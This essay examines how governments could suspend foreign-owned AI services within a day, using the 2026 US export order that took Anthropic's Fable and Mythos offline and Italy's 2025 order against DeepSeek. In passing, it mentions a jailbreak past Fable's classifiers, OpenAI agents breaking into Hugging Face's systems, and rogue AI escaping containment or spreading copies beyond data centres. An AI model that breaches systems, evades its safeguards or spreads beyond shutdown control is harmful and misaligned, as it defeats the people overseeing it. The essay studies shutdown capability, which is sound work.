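# Government power to suspend a foreign-owned AI system within 24 hours without the parent company's help

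## What has to be stopped, and who can reach it

A government suspends an AI system when it stops the system's service to users in its country but keeps the option of restoring it, unlike a permanent ban or deletion of the system. Suspension is simplest when the owner is under that government's jurisdiction, because officials can send the firm an order and its engineers can carry it out. Many countries have no such firm. Their banks, ministries and private citizens use AI systems whose parent company (the firm that owns the system and ultimately controls how it operates) has its headquarters, engineers and most of its machines abroad. If that company refuses an order, stalls or cannot be reached, the government must stop the service by other means or wait.

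After a US order took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, wrote that the brief shutoff was increasing Europe's desire for AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI a country depends on. Relying on machines and administrators abroad may also leave a country unable to stop a service it does not want. Legislators in Washington have so far focused on the developer's ability to shut systems down. The bill announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The company would still control the shutdown, so this would be little help to a foreign government the company ignores. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License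 to Kill AI?*, criticize the proposals more broadly for being vague about who can order a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

### The path of one request

Strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. Even one request can involve many separate parts. Suppose an accountant in Nairobi asks an AI assistant to read an invoice and email the supplier about it.

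She types the request into an app or a web page. Apple or Google can withdraw the app from its store in one country, although a copy already on her phone will usually keep working. The web page doesn't depend on an app store. Her device then sends the service's name to a resolver, a directory server that returns the matching numerical address. Her internet provider normally runs the resolver, but she can switch to a foreign one in the phone's settings.

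The request now crosses the internet provider's network and leaves the country, often through a content delivery network, a company that relays traffic for many websites from machines near their users. The provider can block all traffic to the service's address, but this also blocks any unrelated websites that share the address, which is called overblocking. Users can often get past the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends the request through an encrypted connection to another country.

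When a user sends a message, a login server checks her account and perhaps whether a payment firm has collected her subscription. An application server adds the company's own instructions and passes the text to a cluster of specialised chips. These chips hold the model weights, the file of learned numbers used to compute the answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the parent company. Engineers start, change and stop the service through its control plane, the administrative software and accounts used to manage it. A person anywhere in the world with the right control-plane account can block access for an entire country.

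To send the accountant's email, the assistant works as an agent, meaning that it acts through other software, in this case her mailbox. It uses a credential, such as a token or key, that the mail provider issued with her consent and can cancel. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes corporate switches that revoke such credentials from a separate control plane, outside the model's reasoning, so that the agent cannot override them. Credentials matter to a government because a network block in Kenya stops the accountant's next request but does not stop a task already running on a server abroad. The agent could keep writing to her suppliers until somebody cancelled the token or halted the server.

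The parent company usually controls the login, the application server, the weights and the control plane. Most of the rest belongs to intermediaries, which are third parties the service depends on to reach its users, such as internet providers, app stores, cloud hosts and payment firms.

### Law that crosses the border and force that does not

Whether a government can act on any of these parts depends on two kinds of authority. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to apply its laws to persons, things and events. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel, by arrest, seizure or inspection. Ryngaert explains in *International jurisdiction law* that prescriptive jurisdiction can extend to business run from abroad, for example when a foreign firm offers services on the state's territory. Enforcement jurisdiction in principle ends at the border. This limit goes back to the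 *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise power on another's territory unless custom or a treaty allows it. If a statute allowed it, a Kenyan regulator could order a Californian company to stop serving Kenyans and fine it for refusing, but could not send officers to California to turn off the server.

*Against Cyberanarchy* (Goldsmith, 1998) makes the same point about websites. Tobago can pass a law that purports to bind the whole world, but the law has effect only as far as Tobago can enforce it. Goldsmith argued that a state can generally enforce its law against people who have a presence or assets on its territory, people it can sue and then pursue through a foreign court, and people it can have extradited. Foreign courts and extradition are far too slow for an emergency, so enforcement within a day depends on local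 presence, for which Goldsmith elsewhere gives the examples of assets, bank accounts and employees.

A local subsidiary therefore gives the government only limited leverage if it is a sales office without access to the control plane, because it cannot shut the service down. Officials can fine it, freeze its accounts or question its staff to put pressure on the parent company, but the service stops only when the parent gives in. The government's position is much stronger if the subsidiary runs the servers or employees in the country hold administrator accounts, because officials can then order people in the country to shut the service down.

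Using administrator accounts to stop servers abroad may be unlawful. Ryngaert thinks that officials who break into a foreign network probably violate the ban on enforcement outside their own territory, but that logging in with validly obtained credentials may count as domestic enforcement. Whether a state may compel intermediaries to produce data they store abroad is still unsettled. Ryngaert is writing about collecting evidence. Stopping a server is more intrusive than reading data from it, particularly if it also serves users in other countries, so a government that did this would have a weaker legal case than one that only collected evidence.

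A government can give orders to domestic intermediaries, such as internet providers, which can block access to the system without the parent company's help. Goldsmith expected national internet rules to fall mainly on service providers and users inside the country, and to affect foreigners insofar as they depended on those providers.

### Four ways of deploying a system

How much of the request path lies inside the country varies with the way the system is deployed.

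| Deployment | Within the state's reach if the parent company does nothing | Beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote: the system runs abroad and users reach it over the internet | Internet providers; app stores, payment firms and account providers with a local presence | Servers, weights, control plane |
| In-country: the parent company runs the system in a data centre on the territory | All of the above, and the building, its machines and its staff | A control plane abroad; spare servers abroad that could take over the traffic |
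| Resold: another firm, usually a cloud provider, offers the model to its own customers | The reseller's local subsidiary, its data centres in the country and its local customers | The reseller's copies and administrators abroad |
| Customer-run: the user organisation runs the model on machines it controls | The organisation and its machines, if they are in the country | Copies that the authorities do not know about |

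A country without the machines to run AI will find it hard to avoid using systems hosted abroad. Oxford researchers cited in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, in the world. Only 132 of them had AI chips, and these were in just 33 countries. Governments elsewhere will mostly be dealing with services hosted on servers they cannot reach, though they can obstruct access to them.

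Inspectors can reach servers in a data centre on their country's territory, but the people who run it may still answer to a foreign head office. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gathers public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. The researchers could tie only 11% of the value to domestic operators and found no operator for 36%, so the shares are rough. The paper argues that a government that claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control it, since control also depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI all sell "sovereign"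 products meant to reduce this problem. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products give more domestic control over infrastructure and local deployment, but often rearrange a country's dependencies.

When a cloud provider resells a model, the cloud provider may be able to stop it without the parent company's help. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, an Amazon team owns and operates one deployment account per model provider in each region where Bedrock is available. Amazon copies the provider's software into that account, which the provider cannot access. Amazon can therefore stop this copy even if the parent company doesn't respond, but the copy keeps running if a government only blocks the parent company's website. If the reseller is also foreign, the government has the same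 problem with a second company, although a large cloud provider is more likely to have staff and property in the country.

When customers run a model on their own machines, the parent company cannot shut it down for them, even if it wants to help. A ministry that runs its own copy can turn it off the same afternoon. Stopping every copy is harder when there are many, especially with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge emergency shutdown of a rogue system to be relatively straightforward, technically, as long as the system is confined to data centres. They consider the task much harder once copies have spread across personal computers, and are unsure that it is feasible. They are discussing an AI that spreads by itself, but officials would have the same difficulty finding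 copies that people downloaded on purpose.

The same model can be available in all four ways at once, so suspending only the best-known app may not cut off business customers, who are perhaps the model's heaviest users.

### Intervention levels and their owners

*AI Kill Switches*, published in November 2026 by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), borrows the idea of an emergency shutdown system from refineries and chemical plants, where safety equipment halts a process under hazardous conditions. For AI, it sorts the options into several intervention levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who need not be the system's developer but have technical control over the switch and can execute a shutdown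 order.

The possible actions at each level range from narrow to broad. A network operator can block a single address or sever the connections among many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Broader actions do more collateral damage and are not always more reliable. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes cutting grid power, the broadest of the familiar options, as "at best a weak backstop". The right choice also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking addresses or restricting access to the model may be enough against a malicious customer of a commercial service, while an agent that has escaped its contained environment may call for several broader measures at once and more coordination.

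Before it issues an order, a government may need to know where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry out that intervention and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify the result. If a foreign parent company does not respond, the hardest of these is finding someone who can carry out the intervention. The parent usually has the most precise controls, which can shut out one country or one feature and leave everything else running. Without the parent, the government has to find someone inside its own territory who can intervene at another level, and it will often have to accept a less precise action.

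### What "within 24 hours" means

A 24-hour limit needs a defined start and end. The clock could start at the incident, at the government's decision to act or at the delivery of a formal order, and these can be more than 24 hours apart. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the company adopted a rule that responders must pause suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A 24-hour limit counted from that alert would have expired before the breach occurred.

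For judging a government, it is most useful to start the 24-hour clock when an official with the legal power to stop the system decides that it must stop. Detecting a problem before then is a separate capability, often held by a company. The 24 hours include drafting the order, finding the recipients, serving them and waiting for their engineers to act. Public records seldom give the hour of a decision, so past cases have to be timed from the date of the order. This makes the government look faster than it was, because it leaves out the drafting time.

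The 24-hour clock stops when the service has stopped, which is also a matter of degree. Throttling slows a system but leaves it in use. Blocking new requests may not stop agents already at work. Axios describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A national suspension has to meet two conditions. First, people in the country can no longer use the system, except for some residual access (the share of use that continues through VPNs, overlooked copies and the like), which the government should have capped in advance. Second, the system can no longer act on accounts and machines in the country.

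Three conditions apply to every case: the service must stop within 24 hours of the decision, the government must not rely on the parent company, and the measure must be reversible. If a firm obeys an order at once, that shows the order was persuasive, but not what would have happened if the firm had refused. Reversibility matters because officials who must decide within hours will sometimes be wrong, and they will hesitate to use a measure they cannot undo, such as wiping the weights or wrecking the machines. Governments tried many of the available measures on social networks and pirate sports streams before they turned to AI, and the same conditions apply to those cases.

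## The US order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the San Francisco company Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most powerful AI models, and by that night nobody could use them. The case shows how fast a large AI service can stop once its operator complies, which gives other governments a benchmark. It does not show what a state can do about a foreign owner, because the US government was dealing with a company on its own territory.

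Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the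 White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

### The hours of 12 June

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic posted its notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m., judging by the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, posted its own at 9:26 p.m. According to press accounts, access ended at about 10 p.m. Notion, a workplace software company that had built Fable into its product, announced at 3:04 a.m. on 13 June that it had disabled the model,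 according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). That time is probably UTC, which would make it 11:04 p.m. in Washington.

| Event on 12 June (Eastern Time) | After the 1 p.m. demand | After the order arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m.: the order reaches Anthropic | 4 h 21 min | – |
| 8:50 p.m.: Anthropic posts its notice | 7 h 50 min | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 p.m.: AWS posts its notice | 8 h 26 min | 4 h 5 min |
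| About 10 p.m.: users have lost access, according to the press | about 9 h | about 4 h 40 min |
| 11:04 p.m.: Notion announces that it has disabled Fable | 10 h 4 min | 5 h 43 min |

Nine hours is the fairer figure for the time from the decision to stop the models, because officials already wanted them down at 1 p.m. The shorter figure measures only how long Anthropic took to comply. Even nine hours may be too low, since officials told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. Anthropic's side says that the warning came with no earlier sign of a security concern. The think tank CEPA writes that the model went down within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, which barely fits the timeline if Amazon called on Thursday night, as Axios reports.

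The accounts also conflict on whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he would do neither (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to the company denied to Axios that it had refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026). In both accounts, phone calls failed to get the models taken down, even though the government and the company were in the same country, and the models came down after a letter that threatened criminal and civil penalties.

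### Why everyone lost access

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, or releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States, according to the article *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* in Cyber Security News. The letter did not order a shutdown. Releasing the models to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, though not permanent residents.

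Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, but enforcing a ban by nationality would have required it to distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American in the same office. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover.

Lutnick seems to have wanted the models taken offline. Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* cites a US official who said that Amodei phoned Lutnick after reading the letter and realising that the models would have to come offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

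It would be easier for a government to have a system suspended only on its own territory. Companies can sort users by location, at least roughly, and can cut off individual customers. Some weeks before the June order, Anthropic quickly ended one foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos at the US government's request, according to a source cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had precise controls, but the June withdrawal was broad because of how Lutnick framed the order and the lack of time.

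### The cloud platforms

When Fable launched, AWS (2026) announced two ways for its customers to use it, one of which was Bedrock. The Commerce Department addressed its letter to Anthropic, which then asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the AWS notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). AWS had to cut off access itself because Anthropic cannot enter the accounts that hold Bedrock's copies. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic posted its own.

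A reseller can therefore withdraw a model worldwide within hours, and buying through a regional data centre did not protect customers abroad. It is unclear whether AWS would do the same for a foreign government if Anthropic objected, since in this case both companies were acting in line with their home government.

In Notion, users' AI agents that had been running on Fable switched to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model the order didn't cover, and kept working. Stopping one model may achieve little if another takes over the same task with the same permissions and the government's concern is what agents are doing in its citizens' accounts.

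### Nineteen days to restore service

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that the company believed it had already dealt with the problem, but that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, judged its first changes inadequate. Agency heads then approved further fixes one by one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

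Service came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, from the licence requirement for Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, and *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese firm Classmethod, reports that it was working on Bedrock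 that day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its international partners.

The shutdown took hours to carry out, but reversing it took 19 days, nearly all spent on testing and negotiation. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out that officials tied each step of the reopening to evidence, a practice that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. Of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed, only seven had binding stopping requirements, and none of those fully settles when operation may resume.

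### A disputed legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose an export licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public rulemaking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and export regulations that allow a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds for a requirement that covers every foreigner in the world.

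Much of the legal argument is about whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export office treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, a step that would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

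Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another on the answers. The essay finds this weak because the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can reverse-engineer that too with enough effort. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, was more open to the government's position. He thought dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they were necessary for developing or using, say, equipment for cyberattacks. The published letter, however, names the models but no particular outputs.

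Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. By then the models had been offline for eleven days, and the department lifted the controls a week later. An order with a doubtful legal basis can still stop a service within a day if the company complies before disputing it.

### Whether governments should have such a power

Anthropic complied under protest, writing that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but others supported it. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read the report and thought the government's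 response was far out of line with it. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts called for an end to the restrictions, arguing that they took the best tools away from defenders.

Sacks described the flaw as far more serious, saying it made a cyber weapon operable, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of the flaw's severity. But the case for a power to stop a model does not depend on this flaw. A company with paying customers is a poor judge of whether its own product is too dangerous to sell, so someone else must be able to act if it judges wrongly.

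Earlier in June, Amodei had argued that government should be able to block models that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic complained that the June order followed no such process. An executive order signed ten days before the June order had set up voluntary reviews and disclaimed mandatory licensing, so officials turned to export control, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available. In October, after the dispute had ended, the Pentagon official Emil Michael was still presenting export controls as a way to rein in AI companies, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026).

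### What it meant for other governments

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and with no contractual remedy. They divide countries into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", all the others.

British hospitals were piloting Fable when it went offline, according to the MP Al Carns. The British government could not have kept it running for them. Lutnick's threat of penalties worked because Anthropic has its headquarters in the United States, and a British order to continue the service would have required the company to break American law. Britain also could not have issued an order like Lutnick's. If ministers in London had wanted Fable stopped while Washington wanted it running, Anthropic might have agreed to block British users,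 but the decision would have been Anthropic's. The US government sometimes gets what it wants without an order. In the same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, under protest.

Soon after the order, Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". In India, Kohli (2026) made a similar case in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*. The European Commission, which earlier that month had proposed measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology, said the controls "should not be discriminatory".

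In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately using a kill switch against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too. But Europeans lost access whatever the motive was.

Woodward and Rogoyski think that only a handful of states can train leading models. They recommend negotiating guaranteed access, running models on domestic machines and keeping open-weight models in reserve. An open-weight model on a ministry's own computers would have kept working after a letter like Lutnick's, but so would any private copy that the same government might later want to shut down.

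## Italy's order against DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. DeepSeek had already told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. US Commerce Secretary Lutnick could threaten Anthropic with penalties because the company was in the United States, but the Italian authority had no similar leverage over DeepSeek. More than ten months after the order, Italian officials could still get answers from DeepSeek's website.

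DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, offers a free chatbot through a website and an app. Italians could use the website from 2 November 2023, according to AGCM (2025), Italy's competition and consumer authority, and DeepSeek released the app worldwide on 15 January 2025. Downloads surged later that month after the company launched R1, a model that it said matched one of OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost.

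### From questions to an order in two days

The consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained about DeepSeek to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies that run the service which personal data they collected, on what legal basis, whether they stored it in China and what they used to train the model (Garante Privacy's press release *IA*, 2025). It gave them 20 days to answer.

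The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the next day. Apple's store showed customers a notice that the app was not available in their country, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek cannot be accessed on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, said of the disappearance, "I cannot say whether it is due to us or not," according to ThePrint.

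The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they had removed the app from the Italian stores themselves, but did not say why. They also wrote that they had never entered the Italian market or planned to, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not cover what they did. The order dates this reply to 29 January, while the press release announcing the order, Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), dates it to 30 January. Either way, the Garante rejected it within a day. On 30 January its staff found that the app was gone but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on cyberattacks, but existing users could still log in.

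The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), relies on two articles of the GDPR. Article 3(2)(a) extends the law to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, even free of charge. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot reply without processing what the user types, so a ban on processing Italians' data amounts to a ban on serving them. The Garante listed violations including a privacy policy available only in English, storage in China without the required safeguards, and no EU representative. It warned of fines and criminal penalties if the companies disobeyed. The order calls the ban "definitive", but D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, understands it to last until DeepSeek fixes the problems, so it was probably reversible.

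DeepSeek had some basis for claiming to be outside European law. The GDPR's preamble states that a website being accessible from the EU does not by itself prove that its owner is offering services there, and AGCM later noted that DeepSeek had run no advertising campaigns in Italy. But the company had put its app in the Italian app stores and had users in Italy. It soon dropped the argument in practice. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) points out that the company's privacy policy had a section for European users by 14 February. In May, after the Greek data protection authority intervened, DeepSeek appointed a firm in Vienna as its EU representative.

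Having no European office also made DeepSeek legally easier to act against. Many American technology firms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on complaints about them. When a company has no base in the EU, each national authority can act alone on its own territory. The Garante therefore didn't have to wait for another authority, but it had no local company to enforce the order against.

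### Attempts to enforce it

The ban took effect only when DeepSeek received the order. Garante Privacy's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), says the authority sent the order through the Italian embassy in Beijing, which passed it to the Chinese foreign ministry and warned that it could not guarantee cooperation from the Chinese side. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek must have received the order because the company began discussing it. DeepSeek had answered the questions of 28 January within about a day, so the company was easy to reach. Formal service through diplomats caused the delay. A government with a 24-hour limit would need a law that lets an order take effect when officials email or publish it.

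The annual report counts the removal of the app as partial compliance. This is generous, because the order itself records that the app was already gone. DeepSeek may have removed it in response to the earlier questions.

DeepSeek also told the Garante that it was technically impossible to block access from Italy. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI had blocked Italian users two years earlier. DeepSeek itself later promised AGCM that it would show its terms of service in Italian whenever it detected an Italian internet address, and a company that can detect those addresses can also block them.

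Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reports that the Garante then wrote to AIIP, an association of internet providers that does not include giants such as TIM and Fastweb, to point out DeepSeek's violation. No Italian law let the Garante demand that providers block a site for a breach of privacy, although such laws existed for pirated content and illegal betting, so it did not ask them to block DeepSeek. AIIP said it was open to dialogue, but its members did not block the site. The Garante told the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that it cannot enforce its measures if it cannot block an illegal service. It considered asking Parliament for a new law.

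It also hoped for help from AGCOM, the communications regulator, which has wider powers over online services. AGCOM later claimed authority over DeepSeek, arguing that the chatbot works like a search engine and therefore falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. AGCM disagreed, noting that web search is optional in DeepSeek and that the chatbot usually answers from what it learned in training. In December 2025, almost eleven months after the order, the two authorities still disagreed about what kind of service DeepSeek was. A law that creates an emergency power needs to settle such questions in advance.

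AGCM had opened its own case in April 2025 because it thought DeepSeek did too little to warn users about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots sometimes produce. DeepSeek offered to add warnings in Italian, translate its terms of service and work on reducing the errors. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) describes the result as the first version of the chatbot made for a particular country. AGCM was negotiating how DeepSeek should serve Italians even though another Italian authority had forbidden the company to process their data. DeepSeek refused to withdraw its service, though it was willing to change it at the request of Italian officials.

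When AGCM's officials tested the chatbot on 10 December 2025, 314 days after the order, it replied to their questions in Italian. Christakis and Raj reported in late January 2026 that the ban was still in force. By that April, DeepSeek and two other companies had agreed to inform Italian users better, according to Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on 'hallucination' risks* (2026). Stanzione presented the Garante's annual report to the Chamber of Deputies around the start of July, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*. The report still describes DeepSeek's data processing as under discussion among European authorities. As of December 2026, Italians can very probably still use the website.

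### ChatGPT, South Korea and Berlin

The Garante had received much more cooperation from OpenAI. In March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT over similar faults, including poor information for users and inadequate age checks, and OpenAI itself withdrew the service from Italy. By mid-April the authority had set five conditions for the service's return, according to QuiFinanza's *ChatGpt, le condizioni del Garante della Privacy* (2023). OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let people keep their data out of training, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million for the earlier violations, and OpenAI appealed.

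The authority and the law were the same in both cases, so the different outcomes were probably due to differences between the companies. OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe, while DeepSeek offered its chatbot for free and had no office outside China, which left the Garante with little leverage over it.

DeepSeek cooperated far more readily with South Korea. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, emailed the company questions on 31 January 2025 and found that it was passing users' prompts to other firms, including the Chinese technology group ByteDance. DeepSeek removed its app from the Korean app stores on 15 February at the regulator's request, but people who already had the app could keep using it. The company appointed a local representative, stopped the transfers, added an age check and a way to opt out of training, and brought the app back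 on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute this cooperation partly to the Korean regulator's reputation for tough enforcement, which made the consequences of refusing credible.

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or bring its practices into line with the GDPR. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA. Under that article, the platform reviews the content and decides whether to remove it. Apple and Google did not remove the app.

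The Berlin notice also depended on a disputed reading of the law. The commissioner argued that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring data to China. Christakis and Raj reply that the GDPR's transfer rules do not apply when users send their data directly to a foreign company, although other parts of the law do. Apple and Google would have had to decide which reading was right, with no legal duty to remove anything.

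| Case | Whom the authority approached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The firm | OpenAI withdrew the service until the Garante lifted the ban |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | The firm, then informally some internet providers | DeepSeek removed the app; the website and installed apps kept working; the providers blocked nothing |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | The firm | DeepSeek paused downloads for about ten weeks; existing users kept access |
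| DeepSeek in Germany, 2025 | The firm, then Apple and Google | The app stayed in the stores |

In these cases, only the firms themselves stopped anything. The authorities approached intermediaries twice, both times without a binding order and without result. We therefore cannot infer from these cases how fast Apple or Google would remove an app if the law required it.

Even a binding order to the app stores would only partly suspend the service, since installed copies and the website would keep working. Store removal is less effective once most of a service's users have installed the app. DeepSeek's app had been available in Italy for only two weeks, but in that time it had become one of the most downloaded in the world. Christakis and Raj credit regulators with keeping DeepSeek's market share low in the West while its worldwide downloads rose by 960% in nine months. Store removal can explain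 only a little of that low share, since the app stayed in the German stores.

Governments have restricted access more quickly on their own networks. The US Defense Department's IT agency began blocking DeepSeek on the department's unclassified network on 28 January 2025, after employees had used the chatbot for about two days. The agency needed nobody's cooperation, but the block covered only that network's users.

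### Copies outside DeepSeek's control

DeepSeek's model is open-weight, and its code is free to use and modify, as datenschutz notizen explains. A company in Milan can install the model on its own server, so that its employees' questions never reach DeepSeek. The Garante's order binds two named Chinese companies and covers only processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service", so it does not apply to that copy. The server in Milan would have kept running even if DeepSeek had closed its website to Italians the same evening.

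Italians may also use DeepSeek's model through another firm without knowing it. The Turkish company ScaleUp built its chatbot NOVA AI on technology from several companies, including DeepSeek, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*. AGCOM's *Delibera 80/26/CONS* (2026) records that Italians can use NOVA in Italian on the web and as an app. A firm like ScaleUp can run its own copy of an open-weight model, in which case DeepSeek receives nothing, or it can forward its customers' questions to DeepSeek's servers. The order would still apply to DeepSeek if the questions were forwarded, but DeepSeek might see only requests from a Turkish business and be unable to tell which came from Italians.

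Officials could order websites to stop offering the download, but this would not recall copies that people already have. Luxembourg's data protection authority addressed those copies in February 2025, but only by advising people not to install DeepSeek's model files on their IT systems.

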